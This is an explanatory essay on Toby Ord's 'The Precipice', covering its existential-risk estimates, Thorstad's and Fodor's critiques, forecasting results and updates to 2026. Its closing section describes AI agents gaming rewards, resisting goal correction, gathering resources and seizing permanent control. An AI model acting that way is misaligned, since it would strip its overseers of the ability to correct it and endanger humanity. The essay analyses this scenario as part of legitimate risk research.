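# Toby Ord's "The Precipice": its argument, its risk estimates and their reception

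## The book and its case that humanity lives in a precarious period

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a 2020 book by Toby Ord, an Australian moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. Ord argues that humanity has had the power to destroy itself since the mid-twentieth century but lacks the wisdom to handle it safely, which makes protecting humanity's future one of the most urgent tasks today. Bloomsbury published the book in Britain on 5 March 2020 and Hachette published it in the United States on 24 March, as COVID-19 was spreading. Ord had earlier worked on global poverty and founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to effective charities. When the book came out, he was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He now works at the university's AI Governance Initiative.

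Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious form. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation falls everywhere and the survivors can never rebuild it. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible state, such as a permanent world dictatorship. An existential risk is a risk of any of these.

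Permanence matters more in this definition than the number of deaths. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone, a thought experiment that opens David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*. The first war would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, even if that took many centuries.

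### The argument

Ord argues that only nature could end humanity until 1945, and that the natural risk per century must be low because the species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. The period he calls the Precipice began with the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. He puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, almost all of it from human activity.

Ord takes his diagnosis from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that humanity had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that human power grows exponentially on many measures, while hardly any measure of wisdom or institutional ability does. He concludes that people have yet to grow into their new responsibilities, not that they should give up high technology.

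If every century carried a one in six risk, humanity's chance of surviving three centuries would be (5/6)³, or about 58 percent. The chance would be 16 percent for ten centuries and about one in nine thousand for fifty. A period this dangerous is short, because either the risk falls or humanity does not last. Ord expects the Precipice to last a handful of centuries at most, and compares it to named periods such as the Renaissance. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that its short length depends on the risk estimate. At 1 percent per century, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten centuries, and the dangerous period could last a very long time.

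The arithmetic rules out a long period at high risk, so humanity will either reach safety or be destroyed. It does not show which outcome is more likely, and much of the philosophical dispute over the book is about that question.

### Why it would matter

Ord gives five moral grounds for caring, and they do not all depend on the same ethics.

The plainest reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill everyone alive at the time. On almost any moral view, that is reason enough to work against it. But it does not explain why Ord draws the line between existential and lesser catastrophes where he does. If only people alive at the time count, the war in Parfit's example that kills everyone is barely worse than the one that kills 99%.

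Ord argues that humanity could last for millions of years and live far better than it does now, and that an existential catastrophe would take all of that away. His argument relies on longtermism, the view that benefiting people in the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today.

Ord's other three reasons for protecting humanity depend less on how many people might live in the future. The first is that a hundred billion people built and passed down what people alive today enjoy, and a generation that let it all perish would betray their trust. The second treats humanity as a single agent with its own virtues and vices, so that gambling with its survival is imprudent and impatient. Neither requires adding up the welfare of trillions of future people. The third is that if Earth holds the only beings in the universe able to reason about right and wrong, their loss would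 matter beyond the loss to themselves. This argument rests more on the rarity of such beings than on their numbers, but it still depends partly on the future because much of their importance lies in what they might still do.

### What high risk does to the value of reducing it

In an appendix to the book, Ord supplied a model that casts doubt on the natural assumption that a higher risk makes a stronger case for reducing it. Thomas Adamczewski, then an undergraduate, had written a longer exposition of the model in 2017. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended the model and credited both men, though Adamczewski protested in a comment on the paper's forum version that the model was entirely Ord's.

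The simple version rests on three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, with no value afterwards. The expected value of the future is then v times the chance of surviving each century, added up for ever:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at one in six, the whole future is worth five centuries. With r at one in a thousand it is worth 999.

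If a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by f times r. Surviving secures the value of this century and whatever follows, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The project's gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk gives the project more to remove but shortens the expected future it saves in exact proportion. Removing a hundredth of the risk is worth 0.01v whether the risk is one in six or one in six hundred, and eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

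Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, tried several ways to repair the argument of those who think risk is high. If value grows linearly from century to century, the gain is fv/r, or 0.06v with Ord's one-in-six risk and f at a hundredth. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 0.66v. Cutting the risk by a hundredth in every future century yields about 0.06v. *High risk, low reward* also considers cubic growth, which gives about 11v, but Thorstad doubts that humanity will soon be settling space in all directions fast enough to achieve it.

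A fall in later risk changes the picture far more. Thorstad uses Sagan's phrase for it: the time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Take the simplest case, in which the risk is r this century and q in every century after it. Surviving this century is now worth v/q, so the gain is

f × r × v/q

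If r is one in six, f is one in a hundred and q is one in ten thousand, the project is worth about 17v. Under constant risk it was worth 0.01v, so the forecast of later safety multiplies its value by 1,667.

For a perilous period of N centuries, the paper's general formula gives the gain as fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × v(1 − q)/q. Setting N to 1 gives the short formula above. The table applies it to Ord's estimate of one in six, for a project that removes a hundredth of this century's risk.

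| Later risk per century (q) | 1 perilous century | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.17v | 0.12v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7v | 1.2v | 0.33v | 0.01v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17v | 12v | 3.2v | 0.01v |

If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the safety promised afterwards is worth almost nothing today, because humanity is very unlikely to survive long enough to reach it. Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death each day. Fighting to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to spend the remaining days well.

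High risk alone, then, does not make reducing it astronomically valuable. Ord's claim about the stakes holds only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny, and both are forecasts about future centuries. A commenter under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* also worked out that a higher risk per century (r) raises the gain only while the number of perilous centuries (N) is smaller than 1/r. At a risk of one in six, the period must last fewer than six centuries, which Ord's "handful" only just satisfies.

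The choice of model also affects practical comparisons. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what it costs to save lives by reducing biological risk. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and their most favourable estimate was about 13 cents per year of life. When Thorstad added a 20 percent existential risk per century from all causes, the figure rose to $50. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100, so reducing biological risk still compares well in that case, but it is no longer hundreds of times more cost-effective.

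These objections do not affect the argument for reducing existential risk that rests on benefits to people alive today. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be cheap enough to be justified by those benefits. He disputes the claim that such efforts are worth astronomically more than anything else.

### Reasons for expecting the risk to fall

Ord believes humanity is in a time of perils. Because the danger comes from human choices, people can reduce it, and he hopes humanity will reach existential security, a state in which risk is low and stays low. He compares humanity to a young person whose strength has outgrown their judgement, but who may yet acquire prudence, patience and solidarity. A civilisation can have virtues that its average member lacks, so his hope does not require everyone to become a better person.

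Thorstad objects that Ord does not explain why humanity would grow wise quickly, or how wisdom would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. He tests the virtue of unity by supposing that a country with 5 percent of the world's people merged with all the others into one actor. The population its government answers for would grow twentyfold, which would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to that government. Thorstad calls this orders of magnitude short. Only China and India are that large, and the factor is higher for smaller countries. The test is rough, because a government that cares twenty times as much might cut a risk by far more than twentyfold if an inexpensive remedy exists, or by less if there is no remedy. But it is fair to expect Ord to explain how risk would fall from one in six to one in ten thousand, since that is a large drop and "growing up" is only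 a metaphor for how it would happen.

Thorstad finds an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more convincing. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a rising share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad doubts this argument for two main reasons. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas Ord and others mostly fear new technology, which can make safety work itself dangerous (a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it). Second, the result assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, which they clearly don't at present. Settling other planets would not quickly solve the problem either, because it protects well against asteroids and volcanoes, but these make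 up a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate.

In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing every other risk, because he judged the question too large for the paper. That is a big omission in an assessment of Ord, who attributes more than half of his one-in-six risk estimate to AI.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, has offered the most concrete list of mechanisms for a fall in risk. *Duration of the time of perils* credits him with the view that, if civilisation survives, risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. In his view, cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop pathogens, local production would let economies regrow after a shock, and aligned AI would block misaligned AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. He put the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50 percent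 and believed that Ord did too. These one-line sketches provide the kind of mechanism Thorstad requested, but they do not explain why the same centuries of invention would not also produce new dangers.

Another objection challenges the assumption of constant risk. Nobody knows the true rate, and long survival would be evidence that it was low all along. If one in six is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a one in three risk every century and almost no risk, then the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 51 percent, compared with 16 percent if the risk is one in six every century. Anyone alive after those ten centuries should put the risk for the next century below 1 percent.

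This makes the future look longer, but it does not make reducing risk more valuable. The risk never changes within either world, so the simple model holds in both, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is still worth f times v. A commenter in the same forum discussion described the mistake as borrowing the danger from the fragile world and the long future from the sturdy one. Ord's argument requires a single world in which risk is high now and falls to a low level later.

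Existential risk could fall steeply if much of it comes from one-off dangers. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, distinguishes risks that recur for as long as the threat exists, such as nuclear war, from risks that attach to a transition. If humanity builds AI more capable than itself and survives, it may not have to run that risk again. Because AI accounts for so much of Ord's total, this is the best reason to expect a steep fall, although the recurring risks would remain unless something else reduced them.

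### How small a chance is enough?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gave a different reply to Thorstad in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025). He argued that the expected stakes can still be high even if a time of perils is unlikely, because a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make them high.

The numbers above partly support this. If the one-century time of perils has a probability of 1 percent and constant risk has the other 99, the project is worth about 0.18v, nearly all of it from the time of perils. The two cases contribute equally when the probability of the time of perils is about 0.06 percent. But 0.18v is not astronomical. An astronomical value would also require an even lower risk after the time of perils, or later centuries far more valuable than this one.

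Defenders of the astronomical view add the possibility that risk will fall to near zero. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) allows a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these reduce the expected value a hundredfold, which would matter a great deal if only 17 centuries were at stake but hardly matters if the future might hold 10^52 happy lives.

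Thorstad calls this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, from December 2025, he objects that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would assign a probability below 10^−100. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that yields astronomical values combines several strong claims: risk is 10 to 20 percent now, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or more. He sees no reason to start by giving this combination a probability of 1 percent. Each further doubt, about the ethics or about whether the future would be good, then lowers the estimated value by more orders of magnitude, and enough such doubts would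 make even the largest estimates small.

Chappell replied under the essay that he had been explaining how expected value works, not asserting a probability, and that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He has a point about the original paper. Thorstad calls the hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract and the arguments for it "inconclusive" in the conclusion, and neither phrase implies a probability anywhere near as low as 0.06 percent. The later essay does argue for very low probabilities, but it treats each part of the hypothesis as independently improbable. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate has already granted the first part, that risk is high now. If most of that risk comes from a single transition, a quick fall in risk is also likely to be a large one. Neither point supports the claim that risk then stays low for a million years, which is the part for which Ord's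 book offers the least evidence.

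## How Ord estimated a one in six risk this century, and the disputes over it

Ord's one in six is the overall figure in a table that also gives one estimate for each source of existential catastrophe he considered. The estimates cover the hundred years to 2120.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
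| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total anthropogenic risk | 1 in 6 |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 |

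Ord counts "naturally" arising pandemics as anthropogenic because modern life, especially air travel, has changed how diseases spread. The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999², or about 82 percent. That leaves a risk of about 18 percent, slightly higher than Ord's one in six (16.7 percent). Rounding or shared causes could explain the difference. If a world that handles AI badly also tends to handle pandemics badly, the catastrophes overlap and the total risk is lower.

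AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other anthropogenic risks account for nearly all of Ord's total. Without these four categories, it would be about 1 in 300.

### What the survival record shows

Ord told AlterNet, in *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), that natural risk "couldn't really be 1 percent" per century. If the risk per century is r, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries is (1 − r)^2000. That chance is about one in 500 million if r is 1 percent, and about 5 percent if r is 0.15 percent. Any rate much above 0.15 percent would therefore make humanity's survival so far very unlikely.

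Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked this out more formally in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t at 200,000 years, a conservative fossil-based estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*. A rate of 1 in 87,000 per year would give humanity a one in ten chance of surviving that long, and a rate of 1 in 14,000 would give it a one in a million chance. These rates are about 0.11 and 0.7 percent per century.

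Ord puts natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, but the survival record of *Homo sapiens* alone is consistent with a risk more than ten times higher. The genus *Homo* gives a tighter limit because it has lasted about two million years. If the risk were above about 1 in 8,700 per century, the genus would have had less than a one in ten chance of surviving that long. This limit is close to Ord's figure.

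Survivorship bias could distort these limits, since only survivors can look back at their record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for it by assuming that a species must pass some further step, such as acquiring language or science, before it can study its own past. In their simplest model the step arrives by chance at a constant rate, and the limits on the extinction rate μ rise by less than a factor of two however slow that rate is. This is because, if extinction typically came within a thousand years, the few species that became observers would have done so early and would see a short history behind them. The bias becomes severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, which the researchers consider implausible.

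The argument applies better to extinction than to unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, because those could hardly have happened to people who had no civilisation. It also does not apply to dangers that earlier humans never faced.

### Where judgement takes over

Nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years when the book came out. Surviving that long is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because humanity would have a 50 percent chance of doing so even if the risk were 60 percent per century. There is no such record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so Ord relied on his own judgement of the evidence.

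In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk updating the book, Ord explained that he put the risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 because there is no scientifically known way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and he had found no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. According to *Summary of The Precipice*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he held that nobody can be confident the risk from climate change is extremely low until research shows that rapid warming cannot cause extinction. For engineered pandemics, he considered the next hundred years of biotechnology and the growing number of people able to use it.

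Ord intends his figures to show the right order of magnitude, and he warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". He also assumes that humanity will recognize the dangers and act on them. Without that response, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high, or one in three. Anyone who expects a weaker response than Ord does should therefore start from a number higher than one in six.

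### Is a factor of 3 too confident?

Michael Aird, who studied existential risk with the research group Convergence Analysis, thought Ord understated the uncertainty in his estimates. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) said that a factor of 3 sounded "remarkably un-uncertain" for this topic. Asteroid risk has data and established models behind it, but for most of the other risks he thought that even the order of magnitude might remain in doubt after years of research. The largest estimates could also be too high by a much bigger factor than they could be too low, since a risk put at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower but at most ten times higher.

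A reader replied that Ord was rounding to powers of ten. The midpoint between two neighbouring powers on a logarithmic scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" mean the same thing. That explains the factor of 3 but does not justify claiming that accuracy. Also, three of the four estimates that dominate the total are 1 in 30 or 1 in 50, which are not powers of ten.

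Even if each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the total risk could range from about 6 percent, if every estimate is three times too high, to about 47 percent, if every one is three times too low. Independent errors would seldom all go in the same direction, but general pessimism or optimism could make them do so.

Ord argues that such differences matter less than they seem. Someone who puts a risk at 1 in 100 would move to 1 in 10 after seeing evidence that is eleven times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one, which is not much evidence. Either estimate would also justify a serious effort to reduce the risk. This is a fair defence of acting on rough numbers, but it gives less support to the claim that humanity is in a uniquely dangerous period, because that claim depends on the size of the total risk.

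Aird was also surprised by Ord's estimates for "unforeseen" and "other" risks, which are about 33 and 20 times his estimate for nuclear war. Together these risks contribute about five percentage points, nearly a third of the total. Critics have paid them far less attention than AI or pandemics, perhaps because unidentified dangers are hard to argue about.

### A chain of five steps

In a 2020 critique, James Fodor objected that Ord never shows how he derived his numbers, so readers cannot check them. Ord had written that he knows more about the risks than a few pages can convey, but Fodor found this unsatisfying in a book of over 400 pages. In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad likewise argues that Ord gives too little support for either of his pandemic figures.

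Fodor offered a derivation of his own for engineered pandemics, with five steps that must all happen.

| Step | Probability | Fodor's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen able to cause extinction is possible | 1% | It would have to leave fewer than about 7,000 people alive; the deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those infected |
| Building it becomes feasible within a century | 10% | Changing one trait of a pathogen tends to alter others, and biologists understand these trade-offs poorly |
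| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | Few groups want extinction, and testing the pathogen would attract attention |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | 10% | Success in one country would probably be enough to prevent extinction |
| Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% | Far more research goes into curing disease than into causing it |

Multiplying Fodor's inputs together gives 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Fodor's figure covers only extinction, as Aird (2020) notes in a database of published risk estimates. Aird also records that Fodor warned that nobody should take the numbers very seriously, and that another commenter, Will Bradshaw, disputed some of the inputs.

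Fodor treats the steps as roughly independent, which is the weakest part of his calculation. To pass the first step, a pathogen must incubate long enough for infected people to travel before anyone can quarantine them, so it is already hard to contain. Yet the fourth step gives containment a 90 percent chance of success, as if it were an ordinary pathogen. A disease that every government had failed to contain would also leave less time to develop a vaccine.

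If the last two steps each had a 50 percent chance instead of 10 percent, the total would rise to 1 in 20,000. Even if both were certain, it would be only 1 in 5,000, still far below Ord's figure.

The probability of every step in Fodor's chain depends on how far biology favours attackers over defenders, which nobody knows. If there is a 1 percent chance that it favours attackers enough to give each step even odds, that possibility alone contributes a risk of about 1 in 3,200, more than 150 times Fodor's total.

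Correcting for dependence removes much of the gap, but not all of it. Fodor puts the chance that an extinction-level pathogen is both possible and buildable this century at 0.1 percent. That chance would have to be about 17 percent to reach Ord's 1 in 30, keeping Fodor's 20 percent chance of a release and assuming that every defence fails. Ord and Fodor therefore mainly disagree about what biology allows and how quickly the technology will advance.

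### The optimizer's curse

In June 2026 the blogger titotal argued that when a researcher estimates many dangers, the highest estimate is probably too high, even if the researcher has no pessimistic bias. Estimates contain random errors, so the dangers that the researcher has overestimated tend to rank highest. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

His simulation starts with 100 threats, each with a true probability of at least 1 in 10 million. These probabilities follow a power law in which threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. The simulation produces an estimate for each threat by multiplying its true probability by a random error, which stays within a factor of 100 about 68 percent of the time. It then compares the highest estimate with that threat's true probability, and repeats the process thousands of times. In the median run, the highest estimate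 is about 60,000 times too high.

This result depends most on the size of the error. By titotal's rule of thumb, making the typical error ten times larger inflates the top estimate by a further factor of 100. The median inflation also grows with the number of threats, from about 1,000-fold for ten threats to about a million-fold for a thousand. Changing the exponent of the power law from 2 to 1.5 or 4 makes less difference.

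Ord's own margin of error, a factor of 3, gives a very different answer. In this kind of model, the typical inflation of a high estimate is e^(s²), where s is the natural logarithm of the typical error factor, so long as the estimate is far above the lower cutoff. For a factor of 3, s is 1.1 and the inflation is about 3.3. Ord's 1 in 10 would become about 1 in 33, which is roughly the edge of the range he already allowed. Aird's complaint about precision and titotal's objection therefore both depend on how wrong estimates like these are likely to be. Titotal inferred his factor of 100 from the spread of answers in surveys of experts and forecasters.

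The cutoff at 1 in 10 million also affects the result more than titotal suggests. With 100 threats, it implies only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them has a true probability as high as 1 in 10. Under the model, then, Ord's highest figure is almost certainly wrong from the start. An estimate of 1 in 10 can be 50,000 times too high only if the truth is 1 in 500,000, and the two sides disagree about whether any danger is much greater than that.

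Titotal anticipated two other replies. One is that careful estimators may already have lowered their figures to allow for error, although he found no one doing so explicitly in this field. The other is that different groups keep ranking the same few dangers highest, which random error would not produce. He answers that these groups have influenced one another, and Aird gives a similar warning in his database. The curse is a good reason to discount the most speculative estimates more than the well-studied ones, but the factor of 50,000 comes from the assumptions.

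### What forecasters thought

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested such estimates on a larger scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

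The table compares the median answers with Ord's estimates and with a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which Aird's database also lists. Participants in the survey and the tournament estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, and the tournament's definition of extinction included a fall in population below 5,000.

| Danger | Ord | 2008 conference | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
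|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' and well below the experts', but his estimate for engineered pandemics is over 300 times the superforecasters'.

His wider definition cannot easily explain the difference. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years at only 9 percent, and the experts put it at 20 percent. A civilisation that collapsed beyond recovery would almost certainly have lost at least that many people. Only a dystopia, or an AI takeover without mass deaths, could add much to Ord's estimate.

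Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, despite the incentives. In 2025 the Institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had estimated a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Participants who did well on the short-term questions did not consistently give high or low estimates of extinction risk. The results so far give no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1 percent to the experts' 6 percent, and the superforecasters' errors on AI are a reason not to treat the lower figure as the neutral one.

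### How the risks have changed

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the largest risks and judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He declined to give new numbers because the originals were heavily rounded and none had changed much.

Much of the existential risk from climate change lies in the worst cases, and two of these had become less likely. Emissions were no longer near the most extreme of the standard scenarios and were heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists had also narrowed their range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord notes that human action had helped to lower emissions, whereas the narrower range only showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

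On nuclear war, Ord first cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had brought nuclear powers closer to fighting each other than he had expected when writing the book. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in two years. Ord thought that stockpiles, which had been falling since 1986, would probably start to grow. Larger arsenals would also weaken his original reason for a low estimate, which was based on the weapons that existed in 2020.

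Most of the evidence on pandemics came from COVID-19. It exposed weaknesses in health institutions that Ord had admired, and the unity of the first months soon gave way to political division. Governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued much as before. Yet scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone falls ill. AI could speed up biology in general but also help more people make weapons.

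The climate and nuclear changes hardly affect the total. Tripling the nuclear figure would raise the total by less than 0.2 percentage points. Whether one in six is still right depends mostly on AI and engineered pandemics, where Ord saw no clear rise or fall in risk.

His warning about New START proved correct. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification, and President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). But the United States never formally responded, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*,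 2026). Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. No negotiations were under way (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, 2026).

By late September the Kremlin was complaining that arms control talks with the US should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Their declaration also commits the three countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks (Open Magazine 2026, *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’*). This commitment is a modest step and does not replace the limits that lapsed in February.

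## The one in ten estimate for unaligned AI, from 2020 to 2026

Ord roughly derives his one in ten estimate for unaligned AI, the largest in his table, from what he takes to be the overall view of experts. On that view, there is about a one in two chance that within a century someone will build AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. His estimate therefore implies about a one in five chance that such agents, once built, would cause an existential catastrophe. That one in five chance already accounts for the work he expects people to do on making AI safe.

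The one in two estimate comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers depend heavily on the wording. In the survey Ord cites, researchers saw a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Among participants who were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50 percent date was 2138. The first date implies a chance above one half by 2120 and the second implies a chance below it, so one in two is a reasonable compromise. The one in five estimate rests mainly on an argument about why people might lose control of such agents.

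### The takeover scenario

When Ord was writing, the most impressive AI systems were game-playing agents trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a system acts by trial and error, and a numerical reward strengthens behaviour that led to a high score. Ord considered a more advanced version of these agents one of the leading routes to general intelligence.

The first problem is specifying the reward. In a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described an agent playing an Atari game in which crossing the edge of the screen brought up a new map. The agent hopped back and forth across the edge until a prize appeared close by, because this earned more points per minute than playing as the game's designers intended. Human values are far harder to write down than the rules of a game, and in 2020 nobody knew how to turn them into a reward. An agent might learn a slightly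 different goal from the one its makers chose, or it might learn exactly the goal they chose, but that goal might poorly describe what they wanted.

A capable agent would then tend to resist correction, because changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve its current one. It would not need consciousness or a fear of death to do so. Ord gives the example of a pizza delivery robot, which learns in training to avoid falling into a hole or ending up in jail because either would stop the pizza from arriving. Money, computing power and human helpers are useful for almost any goal, so the agent would also tend to acquire them. Ord pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with the power of one individual and gained a large share of the world's power. If an AI system did the same and kept its position, humanity would permanently lose control of its future, which would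 be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

The one in ten clearly covers takeover by a misaligned AI system, but it is unclear how much else it covers. In the 2025 interview, Ord listed takeover as one of four main dangers from AI. The others were people using AI to seize power, AI advice that helps someone build a weapon capable of causing extinction, and a gradual loss of control as AI systems out-earn people and come to hold most of the money and power. He did not know which of the four was the most dangerous. Engineered pandemics have their own row in the book's table, and a permanent human dictatorship could belong under "other" risks. Gradual loss of control might count as unaligned AI, but the book's scenario does not describe it.

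### Fodor's one in 2,000

In a 2020 critique, James Fodor divided the risk from AI, like the risk from pandemics, into steps that must all happen. He accepted a 50 percent chance that someone will build AI able to outperform people in essentially all activities within a century. He then gave a 10 percent chance to each of three further steps: the AI gains the power to displace humanity, it has a reason to do so, and the result is extinction or permanent domination. Multiplying the four probabilities gives one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's one in ten.

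Fodor argued that intelligence alone does not bring power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Ord's three conquerors were not the greatest minds of their time, and they rose by taking over existing institutions and winning followers. Fodor doubted that an AI system without a body could inspire the same loyalty or fear, and thought that any human agents it used might turn on it.

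On motive, he objected that Ord had assumed one design, an agent that maximises a reward. People often settle for good enough outcomes or follow habits, and an AI system might do the same. He also thought that scientists would probably simulate a whole human brain before anyone built general AI by other means, and that people could teach such a simulation values much as they teach children. On permanence, he argued that a superintelligent agent could change its mind. Its programmer's original choices need not determine what it does with its power, just as evolution has not determined what humans will do with their future.

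Ord and Fodor are closer on each step than their totals suggest. If Fodor's three 10 percent figures were each 60 percent, the total would be 0.5 × 0.6³, or about 11 percent. That is roughly Ord's estimate, so Ord does not need to believe that any step is close to certain. At 30 percent each, the total would be 1.35 percent.

Fodor's low figure for permanence is hard to defend. It applies to a system that already has the power to dominate humanity and a reason to do so, and such a system would be well placed to stop people from taking control back. His chain also follows a single AI system, whereas a century would produce many. If ten generations of AI each had an independent 10 percent chance of having a motive to take over, the chance that at least one had it would be 65 percent.

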